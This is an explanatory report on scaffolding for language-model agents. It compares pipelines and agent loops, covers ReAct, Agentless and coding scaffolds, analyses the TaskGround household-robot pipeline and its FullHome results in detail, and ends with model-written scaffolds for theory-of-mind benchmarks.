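# Training-free, model-agnostic scaffolding for language-model agents: what it adds and where it fails

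## What is a training-free, model-agnostic scaffold?

A scaffold is the software around a language model that builds the model's prompts, gives it tools, carries out the actions specified in its output and ends the run. It is training-free if building and using it don't change the model's weights. It is model-agnostic if it works only through the model's inputs and outputs, so that a user can replace the model with another. Programmers use scaffolds to turn a model that writes text into a system that repairs software, searches the web or controls a robot.

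A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Fine-tuning changes some or all of these weights by training the model further on examples of a particular job. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that low-rank adaptation, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources, usually matches full fine-tuning while updating less than 1% of the weights. The prompt is the text the model receives, which can include instructions, worked examples, documents and the user's request. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take in at once, so on a long job a person or program has to choose what to leave out. A tool call is structured text in which the model names a function, such as a web search,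 and gives the details to pass to it.

A language model does not run tools itself. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a bare model answers one prompt and stops, with no loop and no memory between calls.

Suppose someone asks for the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on Friday. A language model on its own has no timetable and no means of paying. It returns advice on where to look, an invented itinerary, or even a message that the flight is booked. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses flight booking to distinguish such a message from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

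Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight on a particular route within a fare limit. The scaffold puts the request into a prompt along with today's date and descriptions of two tools, one for searching flights and one for booking them. The model produces only text throughout, so it replies with a written tool call for that route, and ordinary program code runs the search and pastes the results into the next prompt. The model then picks a flight and asks for a booking. The code checks that the fare is within the user's limit and places the order. When the model writes that the job is done, the scaffold runs a completion check to confirm that the reservation exists before accepting the statement.

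Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide this surrounding work into six parts:

- an interface that turns raw signals from the environment into something the model can read
- a manager for what enters the context window
- a control loop
- an interface that turns the model's output into operations
- a store for files and progress
- a layer that checks, restricts and repairs

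Many sources call all of this a harness. Hugging Face distinguishes the two terms, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that calls the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) treats them as nearly the same thing. An "evaluation harness" is unrelated to either meaning. It is software that runs a benchmark by giving a model or an agent a fixed set of questions or tasks and recording the scores.

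### Pipelines and loops

Scaffolds differ most in what decides the next step. The usual distinction comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. They call a system a workflow if code written in advance fixes the path, and an agent if the model directs its own process and tool use. This report calls a workflow a staged pipeline and an agent an agent loop.

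A staged pipeline for the flight would follow a fixed order: call the model to extract the route, date and budget, run the search in code, call the model again to rank the results, and book the top one. If the fare is gone at booking, the pipeline can recover only if its programmer foresaw that case. In an agent loop, the model would see the error message and could search again, try another date, or ask the user. It could also repeat the same failed booking until the money for model calls ran out.

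Schluntz and Zhang recommend the fixed path for well-defined tasks that need predictable handling, and the loop for problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance. They warn that loops cost more and that errors can compound. For many applications they would use neither, since one well-prepared model call is usually enough.

Many real systems mix pipelines and loops. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds. In nine of them, the model chooses the next step. In Agentless and AutoCodeRover, the scaffold fixes the sequence, though AutoCodeRover lets the model take several turns within a stage. Prometheus runs a loop within each node of a graph, and code controls the transitions between nodes. Aider leaves navigation to the user and gives the model no tools. Eleven of the 13 combine several control patterns, so "pipeline" and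 "loop" often describe parts of a system better than the whole.

### What the two adjectives promise

A training-free scaffold works without updating the model, so it needs no training run and no access to the weights. Someone still has to write the prompts, pick the examples, define the tools and code the rules for retrying and stopping. When Anthropic built a scaffold for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, its engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of the project's root directory, so they changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped. The fix didn't change the weights, but it came from people watching a particular model fail, and a training budget doesn't include that labour.

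*ExpHarness* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines "model-agnostic" exactly. The method must not depend on the model's architecture, parameters, gradients, training procedure or logits (the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each next token). It may use only inputs, outputs and a score for the result. The ExpHarness system is itself model-agnostic but not training-free, because it trains a small helper model to select past experience for the main model's prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has the reverse combination, since running it updates no weights but it is built around Anthropic's own models.

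A model-agnostic scaffold can, by definition, be used with other models, but it won't necessarily improve their performance. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed leaderboard results for 18 models in 2026 and found that one change of scaffold on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant-style tasks, raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Jiang and colleagues also point out that improving the tools around a fixed model is cheaper than training it, but the model's abilities limit what the tools can achieve.

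People want such scaffolds largely because they have no better way to improve a model's performance. The companies behind most of the strongest models don't release the weights, and Feng and colleagues note that many capable models are too large or too inaccessible for outsiders to modify. Developers also replace their models every few months, and each replacement may mean repeating any fine-tuning, whereas a scaffold can in principle work with the new model unchanged. In practice the scaffold still needs checking, and Anthropic describes teams without ready-made tests spending weeks on each new model. Small models that run on a user's own machine are cheap and can keep private documents away from outside companies, but they fail more often than large ones. A scaffold is an obvious way to try to close that gap.

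### Early history, 2022 to 2024

One of the first well-known scaffolds directed a kitchen robot. A language model asked to help with a spilled drink might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by letting the model choose only among skills the robot possessed, such as "pick up the sponge". Their system, SayCan, gave each skill a score:

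*p*(the skill is the right next step, given the instruction) × *p*(the skill will succeed, given the current state)

The language model supplied the left-hand factor, and a separately trained estimator supplied the right-hand one. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product, the scaffold added that skill to the prompt, and the process repeated until "done" scored highest. This is an early case of grounding, which means selecting the parts of a situation that matter to the task and tying the model's words to them.

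With PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and carried out 74%. Without the estimate of success, correct plans fell to 67%. SayCan also worked with another model, FLAN, but less well, planning correctly 70% of the time and completing 61% of the instructions. SayCan is only a partial precursor under the definitions above, because the robot's skills needed a great deal of training and the scoring reads the language model's internal probabilities, which a strictly model-agnostic method is not allowed to do.

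Later that year, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the agent loop its current form, in which the model writes a "thought", acts, reads the result, and repeats. An agent normally chooses from a set of actions that affect its environment. ReAct expands that set to include writing any text as a thought. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context, where the model can use it in the next step.

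ReAct prompted a fixed PaLM-540B with a handful of handwritten worked examples. On FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, it scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, it scored slightly lower than reasoning without tools, at 27.4% against 29.4%. The large gains were in interactive settings. ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 points in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and by 10 points in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

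In effect, the ReAct loop was training-free only for the largest PaLM model. On HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods for the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models, and it became the best only after the researchers fine-tuned them on 3,000 successful runs.

The loop itself also may not be what improves performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that success in tasks such as ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task at hand, not from alternating thoughts with actions. Even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt performance. If this is right, much of the gain came from whoever wrote the examples.

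Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether software repair needed a loop at all. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns over one bug, they observed, with a single bad step spoiling everything after it and no easy way to find which step that was. Their pipeline never lets the model choose what to do next:

1. The model sees the project's directory tree and the bug report, and names suspicious files. A text-similarity search adds more.
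2. It sees only the class and function headings in those files and narrows the list, then reads the full code of what remains and marks the places to edit.
3. It writes several candidate patches and, separately, several tests meant to reproduce the bug.
4. Program code runs the tests, ranks the patches and submits the best one.

Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, the best result among open-source systems at the time, at an average cost of $0.70. The design's weakness, as *PatchPilot* (2025) notes in its comparison of repair systems, is that the pipeline cannot return and revise its diagnosis when no candidate passes validation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a family of models whose developers adopted Agentless with a simpler search for the faulty code but, instead of keeping the model fixed, used reinforcement learning to train it on the patch-writing step.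 TaskGround runs grounding, inference and execution in a fixed order, as Agentless does with its own stages, and like SayCan it takes the current situation into account.

### The production scaffolds of 2026

Barbaste and colleagues examined the source code of eleven production coding scaffolds, most in versions from July 2026, and found a variation of ReAct's loop in every one. For Claude Code, they used a source snapshot that had been circulating since March. The smallest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, needs about 100 lines for a loop, a prompt template, one tool that runs shell commands, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines. Yet in spring 2026 the makers of mini-SWE-agent reported that it solved at least 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, against 69.1% for Codex. The two figures come from different models and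 dates, so they can't be used to rank the scaffolds, but they suggest that a working loop takes very little code. Most of the other code in larger scaffolds handles safety, the user interface, connections to other software and similar matters.

Some of that extra code restores fixed rules for controlling the loop. Yao and colleagues had already seen ReAct get stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, now detects five such patterns. Hermes, from Nous Research, has a completion check that can overrule the model's decision to stop.

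The eleven scaffolds also differ in how model-agnostic they are. Pi, a deliberately small scaffold, connects to 35 model providers, while Claude Code is made only for Anthropic's models. Users can now swap scaffolds too, since OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI in place of its own loop.

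## How does a pipeline of grounding, inference and execution work?

*TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold for household robots that calls its model twice per task. In the first call, the grounding stage, the model picks out the parts of the house that matter to the request. In the second, the inference stage, it lists what should be true once the robot has finished. Program code, not the model, then works out the robot's actions.

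### A whole house and a vague request

One of TaskGround's two inputs is a scene graph, a symbolic map of the house written *S*₀ = (*V*₀, *L*₀). *V*₀ is the set of entities: rooms, furniture, containers, objects and the robot itself. Each entity has a category, a current state (such as open, dirty or switched on) and affordances, which are the actions a robot can take with it, such as switching on a lamp. *L*₀ is the set of links between entities, such as a cup being in the sink and the sink being in the kitchen. The graph covers everything in the house, and most of it is irrelevant to any one task.

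The other input is a request, *u*, in ordinary speech. In one example, a grandmother sees rain blowing into her home office while she waits for a call from her grandson. She asks the robot to get her cup and the small table ready there. The robot has to find out from the map that the window is open, the cup is dirty and the table needs a wipe, because she doesn't mention any of this.

The output is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. Each action applies one of the robot's existing skills to one or more objects, such as Close(window) or Place(cup, table). A valid action changes the scene from *S*ₜ₋₁ to *S*ₜ = Step(*S*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ). An invalid action, such as putting a cup into a closed cupboard, makes the run fail.

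Each task is scored against an answer key (*G*, *P*) that neither the model nor the scaffold can see. *G* is a set of conditions that must hold at the end, and *P* is a set of ordering rules of the form "*g*ᵢ then *g*ⱼ". In the storm example, *G* includes CLOSED(window) and ON(cup, table), and *P* includes "CLEAN(cup) then ON(cup, table)", because the cup is meant to be washed before it can leave a ring on the table.

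### Four functions, two model calls

TaskGround consists of four functions, applied in a fixed order:

- grounder: *S*ᵣ = *R*(*S*₀, *u*)
- inference: *g* = *T*(*S*ᵣ, *u*)
- completion: *g*′ = *C*(*g*)
- executor: *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ = *E*(*g*′, *S*ᵣ)

*R* and *T* each call the model once. *C* and *E* are deterministic code.

The grounder first reduces the scene graph to an inventory that lists the kinds of object in each room, along with their number, states and properties. The inventory is far shorter than the graph because it leaves out the links. The model reads the inventory and the request, breaks the request into goals, and names the rooms and kinds of object that each goal involves. The prompt includes an instruction to list too much rather than too little, because one missing object can make the task impossible. It also includes hints about tools that people don't mention, such as a rag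 for wiping, or a sink and a faucet for washing.

Code then matches these names to entities in the graph and discards any that don't exist, so the model can't introduce an imaginary object. It adds the rooms, containers and surfaces around the chosen objects, along with the robot, to form the set *V*ᵣ. Finally, it restores every link whose two ends are both in that set:

*L*ᵣ = {(*v*, *w*) ∈ *L*₀ : *v* ∈ *V*ᵣ and *w* ∈ *V*ᵣ}

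The result, *S*ᵣ = (*V*ᵣ, *L*ᵣ), is a small part of the house's map. The model chooses only the entities, and the relations between them come directly from the original map. The model still processes the whole inventory at this stage, so a household using a cloud model discloses what it owns and where those things are.

In the inference call, the model receives the request and the slice and returns an ordered list of goals, *g* = (*g*₁, …, *g*ₘ). Goals use a small vocabulary, which in VirtualHome, one of the two test simulators, consists of seven states (on, off, open, closed, clean, plugged in, unplugged) and two relations (on, inside). Code removes goals that are duplicates, use unsupported terms, name objects outside the slice, or are already true at the start.

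The completion function adds goals that people take for granted. Its rules include closing an appliance before turning it on, closing a container after putting something in it, and cleaning a dirty surface before placing anything there. Li and colleagues fixed the rules before the evaluation. The formula shows only the goal list as input, but the function must also use information about the objects, since it can't apply the rule about dirty surfaces without knowing which surfaces are dirty.

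The executor takes the goals one at a time and turns each into actions. For CLEAN(table), it has the robot go to a cleaning tool, pick it up, walk to the table and wipe the table. After each action it updates its record of the scene, so it plans the next goal from the new state. It also inserts routine steps, such as walking up to an object before touching it, freeing a hand before grasping, or opening a closed container before reaching inside.

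### The dishwasher door

Suppose a dirty cup is on the coffee table and a fresh one is in a kitchen cupboard. The owner asks the robot to bring a fresh cup and get the old one washed.

1. From the inventory, the model selects the cups, the coffee table and the dishwasher.
2. Code finds these in the scene graph, adds the cupboard, the two rooms and the robot, and restores the links. The slice now records that the fresh cup is inside the cupboard and that the dishwasher is closed.
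3. The model returns three goals: ON(fresh_cup, coffee_table), INSIDE(dirty_cup, dishwasher) and ON(dishwasher). With two objects, ON means "on top of". With one, it means "switched on".
4. The goal list has the dishwasher running but doesn't mention its door. The completion rule for appliances inserts CLOSED(dishwasher) before ON(dishwasher).
5. The executor sends the robot to the cupboard, has it open the door, take the fresh cup and put it on the coffee table. The robot then picks up the dirty cup, walks to the dishwasher, opens it, puts the cup in, closes the door and switches the machine on.

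The three goals and the missing fourth come from Li and colleagues' running example, which uses the omission to show what a model may leave out. The scaffold's instructions can contribute to this omission. The model is prompted to list only changes from the current state, and code deletes any goal that is true at the start. A dishwasher that starts out closed already satisfies CLOSED(dishwasher). It is open later only because the executor opened it to put the cup in, so the completion rule has to supply the missing goal.

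Three tasks where direct prompting failed show what the other functions do. In the first, someone on the office couch wants bread, which is in the freezer. GPT-4o wrote placeholders such as "dining_area_id" where the simulator needed real object numbers. GPT-4.1 used real numbers but walked only as far as the room and tried to grab the bread through a closed freezer door. In the second, the owner wants every light and screen off at bedtime, and both models tried to switch off a ceiling lamp that has no switch. In the third, someone plans to have a sandwich and "sip some water", and both models wiped surfaces but didn't wash the cup.

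GPT-5 got all three right without help, and TaskGround fixed them for the other two models. The freezer needed only the executor's routine steps. The cup needed a completion rule that serving water calls for a clean cup. A dishwasher has to be closed because it won't run with its door open, but a robot can serve water in a dirty cup, so the cup rule encodes what people usually want.

### Token costs

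Direct prompting sends the full scene graph to the model in one call. TaskGround sends an inventory in one call and a slice in the other. Li and colleagues counted the input tokens per task, using GPT-4o's tokenizer throughout:

| Tasks | Direct prompting | *R* call | *T* call | TaskGround total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome, goal | 84,300 | 2,030 | 2,680 | 4,710 | 17.9× |
| VirtualHome, process | 84,300 | 2,030 | 2,660 | 4,690 | 18.0× |
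| BEHAVIOR, goal | 30,800 | 2,000 | 3,300 | 5,300 | 5.8× |
| BEHAVIOR, process | 23,800 | 2,000 | 4,100 | 6,100 | 3.9× |

TaskGround's input varies little, from 4,700 to 6,100 tokens, so the saving depends mostly on the size of the full graph. The headline figure of "up to 18×" applies to one large VirtualHome apartment, and a smaller map would bring a smaller saving. These counts exclude output tokens, which providers usually charge for at a higher rate. GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort and produced hidden reasoning before each answer, twice per task with TaskGround and once without, so the saving in money could be smaller than the saving in input tokens.

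### FullHome and the results

To test the scaffold, its developers made FullHome, a set of 400 household tasks in two existing simulators. Of these, 300 come from VirtualHome and 100 from BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of everyday activities in simulated houses. The developers started with 840 candidates and kept a task only if a reference solution ran in the simulator and met every condition in the answer key, and human reviewers found the request natural and clear.

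The tasks come in two kinds. A goal task is solved if the final scene satisfies *G*. A process task also requires the robot to follow the ordering rules in *P*. For each process task, the developers checked that a robot could reach the right final state while breaking those rules, since otherwise the rules would test nothing. Only 135 of 420 process candidates passed all the filters.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with direct prompting on the left of each arrow and TaskGround on the right.

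| Model | VirtualHome goal (200 tasks) | VirtualHome process (100) | BEHAVIOR goal (65) | BEHAVIOR process (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 → 49.0 | 5.0 → 37.0 | 32.3 → 52.3 | 23.3 → 35.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0 → 57.0 | 4.0 → 34.0 | 32.3 → 64.6 | 17.1 → 45.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.5 → 48.5 | 2.0 → 19.0 | 9.2 → 38.5 | 5.7 → 37.1 |
| GPT-5 | 45.5 → 73.5 | 26.0 → 46.0 | 46.2 → 64.6 | 31.4 → 51.4 |
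| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5 → 63.0 | 15.0 → 36.0 | 27.7 → 47.7 | 25.7 → 42.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 5.0 → 43.5 | 1.0 → 23.0 | 10.8 → 43.1 | 11.4 → 40.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0 → 37.0 | 1.0 → 19.0 | 0.0 → 29.2 | 5.7 → 34.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 → 47.5 | 10.0 → 29.0 | 1.5 → 43.1 | 14.3 → 40.0 |

TaskGround did better in all 32 comparisons, by between 12.2 and 48 points. Most of these gains are far too large to be due to chance. The BEHAVIOR process column is the least reliable, because a single task there changes the score by almost three points. GPT-4o's two figures in that column also don't correspond to any whole number of tasks out of 35, so a few tasks may be missing from its count. GPT-5 gained the fewest points on VirtualHome goal tasks, but it had the least room to improve.

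With direct prompting, five of the eight models solved 8% or fewer of the VirtualHome goal tasks. Qwen3.5-9B scored zero, but it may still have understood some requests, since a single invalid action or made-up object number is enough to fail a task. Part of TaskGround's benefit is that its output can be executed.

Li and colleagues also claim that their scaffold makes Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run locally, "competitive with GPT-5" when GPT-5 is prompted directly. The reported percentages correspond to 166 tasks solved by Qwen3.5-9B with TaskGround and 158 by GPT-5 without it. That is roughly a tie, and chance variation can't be measured because the table gives only one figure per cell. The result is still impressive for a 9-billion-parameter model, but GPT-5 solved 253 tasks when it also had TaskGround. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than those in the table,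 and it is unknown how much TaskGround would improve them.

### Separating the steps

The developers removed parts of the scaffold in an ablation on the VirtualHome tasks to see how much each one mattered. With grounding alone, the model still wrote the actions, and several models performed poorly. Having the model write goals instead of actions brought large gains, especially for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B, and the completion rules brought further gains. When the developers replaced the model's slice with a correct one from the answer key, success rose again but was still not perfect, so models made mistakes in inference even when they had the right objects.

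A second test measured two things separately. Recall is the share of the truly relevant entities that a method found, |*V*ᵣ ∩ *V*\*| / |*V*\*|, where *V*\* is the correct set. Recovery is the share of the hidden conditions in (*G*, *P*) that the method met. These are the results for VirtualHome process tasks, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B recall | Qwen3.5-9B recovery | GPT-5 recall | GPT-5 recovery |
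|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 27.1 | 21.3 | 78.0 | 49.8 |
| Model picks objects, then writes actions | 44.6 | 25.0 | 83.9 | 51.6 |
| TaskGround's grounding, then model writes actions | 80.7 | 15.8 | 90.0 | 49.3 |
| Full TaskGround | 80.5 | 52.5 | 91.7 | 67.2 |

Replacing Qwen3.5-9B's own object selection with TaskGround's grounding nearly doubled the number of relevant objects available to it but lowered recovery from 25.0% to 15.8%. Recovery rose to 52.5% only when the model listed goals and code generated the actions. Li and colleagues explain that small models write longer action sequences when shown more relevant objects, which gives them more chances to omit a step and stop the run. If so, the drop doesn't mean that the model understood less of the request, because a run that stops early can't meet conditions that depend on later actions. On goal tasks, the same grounding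 raised Qwen3.5-9B's recovery from 19.5% to 43.8% even without goal inference.

The ablation switches from actions to goals and adds the executor at the same time, so the large gain might come from asking the model an easier question or from code that fills in routine steps such as opening the freezer. A version in which the model wrote the actions and code inserted the missing routine steps would help separate the two. The ablation also does not test inference and execution on the full scene graph, without grounding. The token counts show that grounding saves money, but it is unclear how much it adds to success once the model only has to list goals.

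### Against an agent loop

The direct-prompting baseline gets one attempt. When GPT-4.1 tried to take the bread from the closed freezer, the simulator returned an error, but the error wasn't passed back to the model. TaskGround didn't test an agent loop, which would have given the model the error message and a chance to open the door.

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, gives a rough idea of how much error messages help. It tested models in the same two simulators but supplied the goals in formal terms. When GPT-4o was allowed up to three retries, each with an explanation of what had gone wrong, its success in writing action sequences rose from 65.2% to 77.4%, and runs with a missing step fell from 25.3% to 14.1%. A few retries would probably have made some of the same repairs as TaskGround, but this gain of 12 points is much smaller than the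 41 that GPT-4o gained from TaskGround on VirtualHome goal tasks. The retry messages also listed any goals that the plan had failed to meet, which nobody could tell a robot in a real home. Without that list, retries would not help with the dirty cup, because no action fails.

A more recent comparison favours the loop. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) tested three planners, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, on seven long household tasks. A ReAct loop succeeded in 45.3% of 450 runs and VLM-TAMP in 32%. VLM-TAMP resembles the later stages of TaskGround because the model proposes subgoals in formal terms and a symbolic planner turns them into actions.

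VLM-TAMP was better at avoiding actions whose preconditions weren't met, which is what its symbolic planner is for. It attempted such an action, like picking up an object from across the room, in 13.8% of runs, against 46.0% for the loop. But it sometimes stopped after completing its subgoals without checking whether the whole task was done. In 34.9% of runs, it found an object but never put it where it belonged, against 12.9% for the loop. TaskGround also lacks this check, so if the model leaves out a goal and no completion rule adds it, the robot stops when it finishes the list.

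VLM-TAMP is a different system from TaskGround, and many of these runs began with a faulty map. But when the map was accurate, the loop scored 0.71 and VLM-TAMP 0.37 on a measure that combines the share of the task completed with the number of actions used. The FullHome results show that TaskGround beats a single direct prompt by a wide margin, but not that it beats a loop built on the same model, and the nearest evidence suggests that it might not. TaskGround would very likely need fewer model calls, since a loop calls the model again at every step.

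### Rules that match the test

Li and colleagues based the ordering rules in FullHome's process tasks on common household routines. They list cleaning before serving, preparing a surface before placing objects on it, loading an appliance before running it, and closing it before switching it on. The completion rules encode mostly the same routines. The code doesn't use the answer key, and writing the rules in advance is fair. But the same team chose which routines to test and which to build in, and the prompt for direct prompting doesn't mention those routines.

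The process results therefore measure how well TaskGround does when its designers already know the household's habits. The developers likewise say the VirtualHome tasks resemble a robot working in a known home, where someone can specify the routines beforehand. In a home with other habits, the rules would add less until someone rewrote them. It would be useful to test the direct prompt with the same routines added as plain sentences. The main finding doesn't depend on the rules, since inference and execution brought large gains without them.

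The scoring also favours a scaffold that does too much, because a goal task counts as solved if the required conditions hold at the end, and extra actions are penalised only if they undo one of those conditions. For example, a robot would lose no marks for washing a cup still half full of someone's coffee. The inclusive grounding prompt and the completion rules both encourage extra actions, and FullHome scores can't show how often TaskGround does something nobody wanted.

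### Perfect maps and reliable hands

FullHome's scene graph is always complete and correct, which no real robot's map will be. In the experiment by Muriki and colleagues, the loop's combined score fell from 0.71 with an accurate map to 0.55 when the map lacked relevant facts and 0.52 when it was out of date. The effect varied by planner. VLM-TAMP did slightly better with an outdated map than an accurate one, and the experiment could not show why. TaskGround reads the map once and makes no further observations of the house. If the cup has moved since, the executor will send the robot to the wrong place, and the design has no way to detect the error.

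A symbolic map also supplies object labels, which an agent using a camera has to work out from images. *Search, Ground, Plan* (Vijayakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on a harder version of the problem in a physics simulator, with camera images and, in two of three settings, objects hidden in drawers and cabinets. In its scaffold, GRAB-TAMP, the model states what each object must be able to do. The scaffold then searches the scene until code has verified a suitable object for every role, and only then plans. It succeeded in 54.0% of feasible trials. The tasks are too different to compare this score with Qwen3.5-9B's scores on FullHome, but the result suggests that small models can benefit from this kind of structure outside a symbolic world.

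In the same experiment's workshop setting, where the robot had to find a compatible screw and driver, VLM-TAMP's plans covered 99.6% of the required goals, but only 26.2% of its trials succeeded when the robot carried them out. A plan can include the right type of tool but the wrong one for the screw. This failure doesn't arise in FullHome, where any object labelled a cup in the scene graph works as a cup.

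More structure didn't always help. In the living-room setting, every object was visible from the start, a condition that FullHome assumes throughout. GRAB-TAMP succeeded in 31.7% of trials there, while the three rival scaffolds succeeded in 60.0% to 88.3%. Vijayakumar and colleagues suspect that GRAB-TAMP created ambiguities by splitting simple tasks into more roles than they needed.

In FullHome, skills always work when their preconditions hold. If the executor writes Place(cup, table), the cup ends up on the table. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in BEHAVIOR with actions that failed at random. When each action had a 5% chance of failing, a fixed plan succeeded 50% of the time. At 10% it succeeded 15% of the time, and at 20% only 5%. With up to three chances to replan, GPT-4o succeeded 65%, 55% and 45% of the time. The sample was probably small, since all of these figures are multiples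 of five, but success clearly fell as actions failed more often, and replanning helped. TaskGround's executor can't replan, and it updates its record of the scene as if each action had worked. TaskGround's success rates therefore measure how often it produces a correct plan, and a robot that sometimes drops things would do worse.

### One apartment

All 300 VirtualHome tasks take place in the same four-room apartment. Objects vary in position and state from task to task, but the layout stays the same. This does little harm to the comparison between TaskGround and direct prompting, since both are tested in the same apartment. It is a bigger problem for the claim that the scaffold will adapt to new homes without retraining, because prompts and rules developed using one apartment may suit that apartment unusually well.

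The scaffold also improved all eight models on both kinds of task in BEHAVIOR, whose 100 tasks are set in four other houses. On goal tasks, every model gained fewer points than in VirtualHome, with GPT-4o gaining 20 points instead of 41. This is partly because direct prompting worked better for most models on BEHAVIOR's shorter maps than it had in VirtualHome, which left less room for improvement.

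## Which parts of a scaffold produce the gains?

The clearest gains come from parts that move work from the model to ordinary program code. TaskGround's ablation also suggested this, but it couldn't separate the effect of an easier question from that of the code behind it. Three studies from August to October 2026 examine components in other settings: short questions about what people believe, file-producing tasks on a laptop, and software repair.

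### Scaffolds written by models

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, used theory-of-mind questions to find out whether one model could write a scaffold that helps another. The researchers, from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, combined four existing benchmarks with 3,900 questions in total:

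- BigToM (1,200 questions), where the answer depends on whether a character noticed a change
- Hi-ToM (1,200), which asks about beliefs about other people's beliefs, nested up to four deep, in stories that can include deception
- MMToM-QA (600), which asks what someone believes or is trying to do, given a record of the person's actions
- MuMA-ToM (900), which asks about the beliefs and goals of several people dealing with one another

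The scaffolds were for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. A second model, the builder, received instructions, sample code for calling GPT-5.4-mini, and 195 questions with answers, 5% of the total. It could write any program, test it on those questions, study the mistakes and revise. Builders averaged about five such trials. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full test.

With direct prompting, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488, averaged over the four benchmarks. Across 57 runs with 11 builder configurations, its mean score with a scaffold was 0.763, and every run beat the baseline. GPT-5.5 wrote the best scaffold, which raised the score to 0.912, correcting 1,717 wrong answers and making 105 right ones wrong. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 with direct prompting, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.939 with a scaffold that people had designed for such questions.

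The baseline was a plain prompt that nobody had tuned on the 195 questions, so some of the gain may come from studying examples. GPT-5.4-mini still gained between 0.17 and 0.22 when it built its own scaffold. Stronger builders produced larger gains, which suggests that the quality of the ideas matters too. The number of trials was almost unrelated to the final score.

Qian and colleagues read the code of every scaffold and noted which of twelve techniques it used. Four of them show the range, from tidying up the model's reply to answering without the model:

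- Format enforcement: code finds the chosen option in the model's reply, so a right answer in an odd form still counts. All 57 scaffolds did this.
- Routing: code recognises the type of question and sends it to a prompt or procedure made for that type. This appeared in 54.
- Structured extraction: the scaffold turns the story into a fixed record, such as who was in the room when an object moved. This appeared in 29.
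- Deterministic solving: code works out the answer from rules, without calling the model. This appeared in 31.

Runs with structured extraction averaged 0.790, against 0.736 for runs without it. Runs with deterministic solving averaged 0.775, against 0.750 without it. Special handling of negation, for instance when a question asks for the least likely explanation, had the largest advantage among techniques with enough runs both with and without them, at 0.782 against 0.693. Making the model reason step by step hardly mattered, at 0.765 against 0.758.

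These comparisons show only associations, because each builder chose its own techniques, and a builder that thinks of structured extraction probably writes better code elsewhere too. Every run used format enforcement, so these comparisons can't show its effect, though it could greatly help a small model that often answers in the wrong format. Removing one technique at a time from a finished scaffold would be a much better test.

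### Whose ability does the score measure?

In the 18 runs whose logs recorded whether code or the model produced each answer, the share of questions answered by code had a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy. Qian and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the builder turning work into code, which leaves the weak model less to get wrong.

The correlation may also come from differences in builder strength. The six runs that relied most on code all came from the two strongest builders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning effort. Comparing each run only with others by the same builder lowers the correlation to about 0.5, and that figure is uncertain because there are so few runs. The pattern also has clear exceptions. A scaffold by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.870 with code answering under half the questions, while one by GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.749 with code answering three quarters.

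On BigToM, code answered about 94% of the questions. If a woman leaves the kitchen and her son then moves the milk, she still believes it is where she left it. A program can answer with a rule that checks whether she saw the move, without any wider understanding of people. BigToM's stories come from templates, which makes such rules easy to find.

In one of the Opus 4.7 runs, code answered nearly every question on all four benchmarks, and the scaffold scored 0.879. GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing, so the score would have been the same with nearly any other model, or with none. A result like this measures how regular the questions are and how skilled the builder is at finding rules, and it isn't evidence that GPT-5.4-mini became better at theory of mind.

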